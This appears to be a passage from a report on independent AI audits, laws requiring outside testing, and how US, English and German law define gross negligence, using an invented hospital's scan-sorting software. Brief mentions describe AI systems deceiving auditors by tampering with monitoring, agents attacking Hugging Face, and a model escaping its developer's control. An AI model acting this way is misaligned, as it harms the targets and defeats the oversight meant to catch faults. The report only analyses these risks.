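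| 3. High | Several years; all internals and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. A sample conclusion is that a three-week test with queries found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is much weaker than finding that it cannot help. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its written policies with what staff actually did. A court judging whether a company had been careless would learn more from a level 2 audit.

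Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

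The levels are meant for frontier developers and do not directly address organisations that use AI products, such as hospitals. A search for secret training runs would not show whether a night radiologist sees an alert, and few hospitals could spend $300,000 on auditing one product. Still, any auditor can state how much of a conclusion depends on trusting the developer.

### Who chooses, pays and can sue the auditor

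An outside firm still has a reason to please whoever hires it, and rules on independence may not go far enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) criticises New York City's bias audit law for giving auditors a reason to be only as independent as its minimum rules require. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay for the audit. An oversight board could also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit and require those companies to change auditors regularly. A regulator has less reason than the developer to want a favourable result, though it might lack the expertise to choose well.

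Brundage and colleagues would bar payments to auditors that depend on the audit's result. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit may be too strict for frontier AI, where auditors have very few potential clients. It should be easier to meet in medicine, where an auditor can work for many hospitals. Manheim and colleagues add that any confidentiality agreement should be public, so readers know what the auditor may be unable to tell them.

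Suppose the auditors carelessly approve the software and a patient dies. The hospital has a contract with them and may be able to sue, but the patient's family has no contract. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, leaves open whether auditors should also be liable to the public for faulty work. It quotes The Future Society, an AI policy group, which favoured sharing liability between developers, users and auditors. The group opposed placing all of it on auditors, because that would assume they can detect every new kind of risk. It also warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to escape liability.

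Liability can also deter auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than developers, so they may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. A company might also sue over an honest report that lowered its share price.

A company may close the accounts of researchers who test its product without a contract, or take legal action against them for breaking its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith, responsibly disclose what they find and do not misuse sensitive data. Companies could promise much of this protection without a new law. The protection has to be narrow, because if neither the developer nor the auditor is liable, an injured person has nobody to sue.

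### False comfort and an audit standards board

A hospital with a clean audit report may watch its software less closely than one that never had an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns of "audit-washing", where a superficial audit distracts from the harms it was supposed to prevent or even excuses them. Fixed limits add to the problem because, as Manheim and colleagues point out, a company has a reason to get as close to a limit as it can when safety costs money. If software is allowed to miss 2% of bleeds, its developer may stop improving it once it misses 1.9%.

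Auditors also lack a common method. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the few existing frameworks for AI audits differ in what they cover, what they measure and how they measure it. A developer could therefore choose the framework its product is most likely to pass.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent audit standards board. Developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public would take part, and the board would revise its guidance as the technology changed. It would set broad principles, such as openness about training data, and minimum rules that it could update quickly. Auditors would examine the AI system, how its maker is run and what the system is used for, so medical diagnosis software would have to meet stricter standards than game software. The proposal leaves open whether the board would also license auditors.

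Brundage and colleagues want a body with more power, modelled on the board the United States set up to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit to check it, and could revoke an auditor's licence. Falco and colleagues prefer a separate board for each industry. A health board would know more about hospital night shifts and scanners than a general board would, but a country would have to pay for several boards.

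The case for a board rests mainly on comparisons with fields such as finance, aviation and medicines. Outside audits can fail in those fields too, as they did at Enron. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent companies from gaining influence over the rules. A board could require auditors to test the fallback and disclose who paid them, but it could not ensure that they would think to ask the scanner company about its plans.

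## Where does the law already require outside testing?

The maker of the hypothetical hospital's scan-sorting software would need an outside body's permission to sell it in either the European Union or the United States. That body would mostly review the maker's own test results. Neither EU law nor US federal law would require the hospital to hire outsiders to try to make the software fail when used with the hospital's scanners and night staff.

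### Medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm a wrong answer could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible damage. A tool that decides which head scans can wait would probably fall into class IIb or III.

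The maker of a product in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to check products. Its inspectors examine the maker's quality system, technical files and clinical evidence. They return at least once a year and make a surprise visit at least once every five years. If the notified body withdraws the certificate, the maker has to stop selling the product. Inspectors can test samples, but the regulation doesn't require them to search for inputs that make software fail. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

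In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices itself. Most reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker runs the tests. FDA staff read the results and can ask for more, but they do not normally run the software.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA review, provided that the clinician can independently check the reasons for each recommendation. Tools that analyse scans do not qualify. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis, which the company called the first AI tool for sepsis to be authorised. Hospitals had by then been using Epic's sepsis model for years.

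A maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to its device, which can delay repairs. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes each change, the test the new version must pass and the risks. For example, a plan might let the maker retrain its scan software for new image processing and release the new version at once if it misses no more than 2% of bleeds on 1,000 fresh scans.

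This gets repairs to hospitals sooner, but the maker runs and grades the test itself. The plan also covers only the maker's changes to its own software, so no such plan would have caught the change in the invented hospital, which the scanner company made.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who receives benefits or gets a job, or that helps estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

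Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets the makers of most listed high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The main exception is biometric software, such as face recognition. Its makers may assess it themselves only if they follow EU-recognised technical standards in full. Otherwise, an outside assessor called a notified body must do it, or a government authority if the software is for police, migration or asylum officials.

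Those outside examiners can inspect the training data, and must run their own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy them. When nothing else is enough, they can ask for access to the trained model, which can go well beyond what Casper and colleagues call black-box access. For AI inside medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 adds its requirements to the existing notified-body check.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act overlaps with what an adversarial audit would test, but the maker can comply without bringing in an outsider. The article requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, and mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to make them robust.

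The Act's most explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to a different group, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to conduct and document these tests. They may use their own staff, although a voluntary code of practice from 2025 also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions.

If a system breaks the rules, authorities can order the maker to correct or withdraw it. Fines for most violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People injured by a defective system can separately seek compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive.

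### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of some AI since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before use and publish a summary of the results.

Under Local Law 144, the auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Suppose it recommends 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.6, and the employer publishes that figure. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer can keep using the tool but may still face a discrimination claim. The law also does not require anyone to check whether an unusual CV or a gap in employment makes the software reject a good candidate.

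Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audit reports from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to the Comptroller's December 2025 report on the city's enforcement. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

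### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York already had safety laws for the largest AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring the yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

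Each of these developers must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The auditors check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on the framework and on its public reports, and they assess its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. The auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

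This resembles part of the level 2 audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. The Act does not require the auditors to test a model themselves. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the Act does not specify which tests they should run. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it and get a good report.

In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The EU's usual ceiling is 3% of turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Large developers may worry more about publication than about the Illinois fine.

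California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

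The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Auditors may not judge their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Nobody who worked on the audited system for the company in the past 12 months may take part. Reports must list anything in scope that the auditors did not assess and any important gaps in their access.

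An audit is "covered" if it checks controls a company needs to comply with state law. A university team that probes a chatbot for dangerous advice isn't checking those controls, so it probably wouldn't have to register. That matters because much of the best outside evidence so far, including the tests of COMPAS and Epic's sepsis model, came from journalists and researchers who weren't hired as compliance auditors.

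### The White House accord and federal review

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee make sure that staff fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

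The accord is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. For now, each company can keep its promise even if it chooses a friendly evaluator and a narrow test.

The federal government also plans to review frontier models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government is not publishing its rulebook, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding the review is.

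| Rule | Who examines | What they examine | Must anyone try to break the system? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device rules, class IIa and above | Notified body | Maker's quality system and evidence | No | No certificate, so no sale |
| US FDA review | FDA staff | Maker's evidence | No | Refusal, or a recall later |
| EU AI Act: benefits, hiring and reoffending software | The maker | Its own compliance | The maker must guard against attacks; no outsider has to test | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
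| EU AI Act: biometrics | Notified body or authority, unless the maker follows official standards and assesses itself | Technical files, data and sometimes the model | Outsiders run tests only if the maker's are inadequate | No certificate; otherwise as above |
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The model | Yes, but its own staff may do it | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
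| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and ethnic group | No | Publication; the employer may keep the tool |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | No | Publication; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor, if a company hires one | What the company and auditor agree, or another law requires | No | No penalty for the audited company under these two laws |
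| White House accord | External auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified | Board committee oversees repairs; no legal penalty |

### Whether hospitals, police and benefit agencies escape

The newest audit duties and promises fall mainly on frontier developers and address risks far removed from everyday hospital care. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, for example, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A frontier model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Scan-sorting software that caused one death a week would kill 52 people in a year without coming under the Act.

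The checks on makers give hospitals some protection but, as Epic's alert thresholds showed, cannot replace a local test. A 2024 US rule requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the software they use for patient care, but they can do this with their own staff.

Police face searches come closest to having a legally required outside test, because of the AI Act's rule on biometrics, but even there self-assessment remains possible. In the United States, many makers of face recognition software voluntarily submit it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that measures its accuracy. These independent tests are useful, but they use the agency's own collections of photographs and cannot show how a particular police force handles a blurred image or a doubtful match.

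Benefit agencies have the weakest outside scrutiny. Under the AI Act, the maker of their software assesses itself. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect people's rights before first using them, but the bodies do this themselves. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and to have someone who did not develop it review the assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. The memorandum does not bind states or cities, which run most local policing and many benefit programmes.

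Some states have retreated from wider rules. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that governors vetoed or blocked earlier bills they thought too hard on the industry, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law with one based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

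So all three have this gap, though it is wider for a benefits agency than for a hospital. New York City's law is a partial exception because it puts the duty on the employer that uses the software, but the audit it requires just compares percentages.

### The case for restraint

Audits cost money that hospitals and public agencies could spend on staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. An auditor that cannot afford the computing may have to accept it from the company under investigation.

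Qualified examiners are also scarce. In 2023 the EU gave makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain certificates under its new rules, largely because notified bodies could not process the applications in time. Suddenly requiring every hospital and police force to get outside audits could create the same backlog, or attract cheap auditors who approve everything. This is an argument for California's approach of setting standards for auditors before requiring anyone to hire one.

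Delaying a tool for an audit can also harm patients. In the Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, screening with AI support found 1.4 more breast cancers per 1,000 women. If a country screens 100,000 women a year, waiting a year for an audit would mean finding about 140 fewer cancers, although some of those might never have caused harm. But Epic's first sepsis model was in use for about three years before the Michigan researchers showed how many cases it missed. A regulator has to weigh both kinds of harm, even though the patients harmed by a delay can't be identified and so don't complain.

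Companies also object to having different rules in each state. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that conflicting laws create compliance costs that hurt startups. This objection is weak against the Illinois audit, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger against a duty that covered every small maker of medical software.

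Regulators could reduce these costs by having hospitals share audits. If 100 hospitals that use the same product split the bill for a $300,000 adversarial audit, each pays $3,000. Each would still need a short test with its own scanners and staff, but its employees could run most of it. Rules could also start with software whose errors are hardest to reverse and exempt appointment reminders.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new third-party audit requirements on AI developers. In November 2026, one of its two sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill already exempts state rules for organisations that use AI, so a state could still require its hospitals, police forces and benefit agencies to have outsiders test their AI systems.

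## How does the law tell gross negligence from ordinary negligence?

Even where no statute requires a fallback or an outside test, a court may decide that a careful organisation would have had one. American lawyers often explain such decisions with a formula that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The formula covers only ordinary negligence. Gross negligence requires something more, and legal systems disagree about what.

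### The Learned Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in Manhattan. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before.

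The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the loss. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. A bargee aboard could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so the owner recovered all the damage from the collision. But he could have found the leak and called the tugs, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

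The same calculation works for an AI system's fallback. Suppose the invented hospital could add an automatic check that halts the scan-sorting software when the images change, and keep a second radiologist on call for those nights. Together they would cost $60,000 a year. Without them, there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that a fault goes unnoticed long enough to do $12 million of harm, so the expected harm is $600,000 a year. If the fallback would prevent four-fifths of that, or $480,000, its benefit is eight times its cost, and a hospital that leaves it out is negligent under the formula.

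The hospital could instead pay a second radiologist to work every night. Suppose that costs $500,000 a year and prevents nine-tenths of the harm, or $540,000. This is still less than the harm it prevents, but the hospital would spend $440,000 more than it would on the cheaper fallback to prevent another $60,000 of harm. The formula therefore requires the cheaper fallback but not the second radiologist.

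Hand pointed out that the danger varies with time and place, and is greater when a storm threatens. Five written reports of missed bleeds similarly raise the estimated danger at the hospital. Suppose they raise the chance of the $12 million harm to one in two for the coming month. The expected harm is then $6 million, which is 200 times the $30,000 cost of extra radiologists for the month's nights.

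### Why a wide gap does not settle the matter

When the burden of a precaution (B) is far smaller than the expected harm it would prevent (P × L), it is hard to think of a good reason for leaving it out, so a wide gap between the two is evidence of gross negligence. The gap can't define gross negligence, because it can be wide even when the danger is small. Suppose a $10 warning label would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death valued at $10 million. The expected harm is $1,000, a hundred times the cost of the label, but few juries would call someone who forgot the label grossly negligent.

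The formula also has no term for what the person knew. P is the risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, so it is the same for a manager who understood the danger and one who never thought about it, although many laws treat the two very differently.

The numbers are often guesses. Hand offered the algebra only "to bring this notion into relief", and there is no agreed price for a wrongful month in jail. A written calculation can also become evidence against the organisation that made it. If the hospital calculates that a fallback is worth eight times its cost and then doesn't buy it, the document shows that the hospital knew about the risk.

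Judges had disagreed about the label "gross negligence" even in barge cases. In the earlier cases Hand reviewed, one judge had applied it to a bargee's absence, while another court had excused a bargee who left for the night when no danger was apparent.

### Texas, California and Florida

The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* defines gross negligence as conduct that involves "an extreme degree of risk", judged by the probability and size of the possible harm as they stood at the time. The defendant must also have had "actual, subjective awareness of the risk involved" and gone ahead with conscious indifference to others. This definition includes Hand's P and L, but not B. The low cost of a fallback may help to show indifference, but it can't make a small risk extreme.

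In *Medina v. Zuniga* (2019), a teenage driver whom a jury had found grossly negligent argued before the Texas Supreme Court that his conduct had not involved an extreme risk. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *Texas Supreme Court Confirms Probability of Harm as Necessary Element* (2019) interprets the decision as a sign that the court will keep considering numerical evidence of probability. This could matter a great deal for AI. Software that makes a fatal error on 1 scan in 100,000 poses a small risk to each patient, but it will probably kill about 100 people if hospitals use it on 10 million scans. The Texas definition of gross negligence doesn't settle whether a court should use the risk to each patient or the expected number of deaths.

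California defines gross negligence without mentioning awareness. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) arose after a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy drowned at a city summer camp. The counsellor assigned to watch her had looked away for no more than 15 seconds. The California Supreme Court defined gross negligence as either "want of even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct". It distinguished this from recklessness, in which a person deliberately does something so dangerous that they know, or should know, that harm is highly probable. The court acknowledged that some other states treat the two as the same.

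Conduct can meet one of California's two definitions of gross negligence but not the other. If a hospital tested its software every quarter but ignored five reports of missed bleeds, a patient's family could not easily prove a lack of even scant care, because the testing was some care. They could still argue that ignoring the reports was an extreme departure from what hospitals ordinarily do.

Florida's test is harder to classify. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) defines gross negligence as conduct so careless that it amounts to "a conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of the people exposed to it. The word "conscious" may apply to both nouns or only to "disregard". A person can hardly disregard a danger consciously without knowing of it, but can be indifferent without ever having checked for one. The same section requires "actual knowledge"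 for intentional misconduct but omits those words from its definition of gross negligence, which favours the broader reading, that indifference without knowledge is enough.

### Ignored alarms and missing detectors in New York

New York's leading case concerns a fallback that a person switched off by mistake. In 1985 Holmes Protection monitored the fire alarms of a 42-storey Manhattan building and was supposed to pass any alarm to the fire department. On a Saturday in April it suspended the service for building work, then restored it that night. The building's chief engineer didn't know the service was back on and telephoned on Monday morning to have the alarms activated. The dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, became confused, concluded that the engineer wanted the system out of service, and didn't check. When fire signals began to arrive seven to nine minutes later, the dispatcher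 ignored them.

The owner sued Holmes and other companies for more than $7 million. Holmes's contract excluded liability for negligence, or else limited it to $250 or 10% of the annual fee, whichever was less. The trial judge regarded the events as a misunderstanding and dismissed the owner's claims against Holmes. *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992) held that the clauses would not protect Holmes if it had been grossly negligent, and that this question had to go to trial. The dispatcher apparently did not believe there was a fire, so a New York plaintiff can at least reach trial without proving that the operator understood the danger.

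The wording of the test is nevertheless severe. *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (Ciparick, 2012) quotes *Sommer* for the rule that gross negligence must "smack" of intentional wrongdoing and show "reckless indifference to the rights of others". New York courts have also said that it differs from ordinary negligence "in kind, not only degree". California's "extreme departure" standard sounds much more like a difference of degree.

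Two New York burglary cases show where the line between ordinary and gross negligence may fall for AI. In one, a fur dealer said his alarm company should have fitted two motion detectors on each floor instead of one, added a shock sensor and inspected the premises after he moved in. The court treated these omissions as ordinary negligence. In the other, a bank whose vault was burgled alleged that its two alarm companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning, and had neither investigated nor told the bank. An expert counted 17 telephone line failures in the three months before the burglary. Judge Ciparick held that these allegations, if true, amounted to gross negligence.

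By analogy, a company that fits one detector where two would be better, or never inspects its system after installation, has probably committed no more than ordinary negligence under New York law. A company that knows its detector keeps failing and tells nobody runs a much greater risk of being found grossly negligent. But both decisions concerned stolen property and contracts between businesses, so a court might judge a missing detector more harshly if it would have protected patients or pedestrians.

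### English manslaughter and German gross fault

In English criminal law, a fatal mistake can be manslaughter if it was grossly negligent. The leading case is the House of Lords decision in *R v Adomako* (1994), in which an anaesthetist failed to notice that a patient had become disconnected from the ventilator, and the patient died from lack of oxygen. The anaesthetist meant no harm, and the issue was whether his mistake was bad enough to be a crime.

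Lord Mackay, who gave the main judgment, left this to the jury, who must decide whether, given the risk of death, the defendant's conduct was "so bad in all the circumstances" that it was criminal. The test is partly circular, since jurors are to convict of a crime if they think the conduct was a crime. Lord Mackay admitted this in the judgment, also listed as *Regina v Shulman, Regina v Prentice, Regina v Adomako; Regina v Holloway*, but thought that a more exact definition would give only "a spurious precision".

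Later courts have added some limits. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins Dixon MPM North West Ltd* (2021) summarises a 2020 Court of Appeal decision that lists six things prosecutors must prove. One is a serious and obvious risk of death at the time of the breach; a risk of injury or illness, even a serious one, is not enough. According to an older prosecution document that the Gosport Independent Panel published, the defendant need not have appreciated the risk if it would have been obvious to a reasonable person in the same position.

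The German Civil Code defines ordinary negligence as a failure to take the care that a situation requires, but leaves the courts to define gross negligence (*grobe Fahrlässigkeit*). They look for an unusually serious breach in which someone ignored what should have been obvious to anyone. The person need not have thought of the danger, but the breach must be inexcusable for that individual. Under this test, the New York dispatcher's inexperience might excuse him, but the company that put an untrained substitute in charge of fire alarms might still be grossly negligent.

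These differences matter for the hospital manager who left five written warnings unopened. The results in the last column are only probable, because a judge or jury would decide each one.

| Law | Test | Must the defendant have known of the danger? | The manager who opened none of the five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Extreme risk, plus awareness and conscious indifference | Yes | Not gross, unless other evidence shows that she knew |
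| Florida | Conscious disregard or indifference to life, safety or rights | Unclear | Arguably gross, as indifference |
| California | Lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct | No | Probably gross |
| New York (contract clauses) | Reckless indifference that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing | Not expressly, but knowledge weighs heavily | Possibly gross, as with the bank's alarms |
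| England (manslaughter) | Conduct so bad that a jury judges it criminal, with an obvious risk of death | No | Uncertain, because *Rose v Regina* requires a foreseeable risk of death |
| Germany | Unusually serious and inexcusable breach | No | Probably gross |

If she had read and understood the reports, she could be grossly negligent under any of the six tests, though a Texas court would still have to find that the risk was extreme.

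Requiring awareness can reward people for not looking. Defenders of the requirement can answer that punishment should fall on someone who chose to run a risk, and that a careless person still owes compensation. Awareness is also easier to prove than it may seem, since jurors can infer it from circumstances. A Texas jury might infer that the manager had some idea what five emails headed "patient safety" were about.

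### Punitive damages

In Florida and Texas, the main reason to prove gross negligence is to win punitive damages. Both states require "clear and convincing" evidence for these damages, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. The Texas code describes clear and convincing evidence as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction". A Texas jury must also be unanimous about both liability for punitive damages and the amount.

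Texas then usually limits punitive damages to twice the economic loss, such as lost wages, plus up to $750,000 of the award for non-economic harm, such as pain. If that comes to less than $200,000, the maximum is $200,000. Suppose a faulty driverless car disables an engineer, who loses $1 million in income and costs and receives $3 million for pain and disability. The maximum is $2.75 million. If the victim is a pensioner with the same injuries but only $50,000 of economic loss, the maximum is $850,000, less than a third as much for the same conduct by the company.

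In Florida, an employee's gross negligence makes the employer liable for punitive damages only if the employer knowingly took part, its managers knowingly condoned or approved the conduct, or the company itself was grossly negligent in a way that contributed to the harm. So an engineer's careless change to a model would not be enough, but a director's decision to keep the model running after learning of the fault might be. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* reports that a Florida jury applied the state's definition of gross negligence to Tesla in 2025 and awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

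### Contracts and insurance

Software vendors often limit what they will pay if their product fails. Suppose a hospital in New York owes a patient's family $5 million because of a fault in its scan-sorting software, and its contract limits the vendor's liability to $250, as the alarm contracts did. The hospital can recover only $250 if the vendor was ordinarily negligent, but the limit does not apply if the vendor was grossly negligent. New York's rule covers full exclusions of liability and nominal limits. A limit of one year's fees, perhaps $100,000, might not count as nominal, so the hospital might be held to it even if the vendor was grossly negligent.

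A vendor can sometimes get the same result with a differently worded clause. One of the bank's two alarm companies, Diebold, escaped liability completely, even though the allegations against it amounted to gross negligence, because the bank had promised to insure itself against theft and to look only to its insurer for the loss. The other company, ADT, had no such clause, so the bank could go on suing it. A vendor may also have its customer promise to cover any claims that other people bring, which lawyers call an indemnity. Barclay Damon's *Indemnification Provision in Alarm-Monitoring Contract Valid Despite Unresolved Questions of Fact* (2018) reports that a New York court upheld one while gross negligence was still in dispute. Such a clause might let an AI vendor pass a patient's claim on to the hospital.

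Courts are less willing to enforce clauses that individuals sign. The drowned girl's mother had signed a release covering "any negligent act", but the California Supreme Court held that such releases generally can't cover future gross negligence. In January 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals likewise let a gross negligence claim go ahead despite a signed release, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Swanson v. Bittersweet Ski Resort, Inc* (2026). Hospital patients in California may not need to show gross negligence to overcome a release. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a research hospital had required a patient to sign, although he was suing over ordinary negligence. It reasoned that a patient who needs treatment is in no position to bargain.

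Gross negligence can also affect what insurance covers. In Germany, an insurer may pay less for damage to the policyholder's own property if the policyholder caused it by gross negligence, depending on how serious the fault was. German liability insurance, which pays for harm to others, normally excludes only intentional harm. In the United States, liability policies commonly cover negligence of any degree, but several states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so a grossly negligent company there may have to pay those damages itself.

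Insurers may also start to examine precautions before any accident happens. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) predicts that evidence of testing and oversight will matter more when insurers decide whether to cover AI and on what terms. One reason is that a single fault in a widely used model can produce thousands of claims at once.

### Immunity and criminal charges

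Some public bodies are immune from claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, so the distinction can decide whether someone suing them gets any compensation. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2020) let a man continue his claim over a police officer's driving because a jury could find it grossly negligent. In California, firefighters can lose a similar protection through gross negligence or bad faith (*Borel v. City of Murrieta*, California Court of Appeal).

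In England, gross negligence manslaughter carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Prosecutors can also charge an organisation with corporate manslaughter if it caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care and the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach. Both offences require a death, so neither applies if a false match in a face search puts an innocent man in jail for a month, however careless the police or the software company were.

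### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. According to Clyde & Co, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

Suppose the man with the missed bleed dies in an EU country, and the sorting software reached the market after that date. His family has to show that the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect. They do not have to find out whether the developer received warnings or anyone there read them. In judging the software's safety, the court can consider how other products might foreseeably affect it, such as the scanner with new image processing in this case.

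Proving a defect in a complex AI system could still be hard for a family with no access to it. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, or if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. In some very technical cases, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The family could also argue that people are entitled to expect a fallback in software that decides which patients can wait.

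In most countries, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove than "we did not know", because it depends on what anyone could have known rather than on what the company knew.

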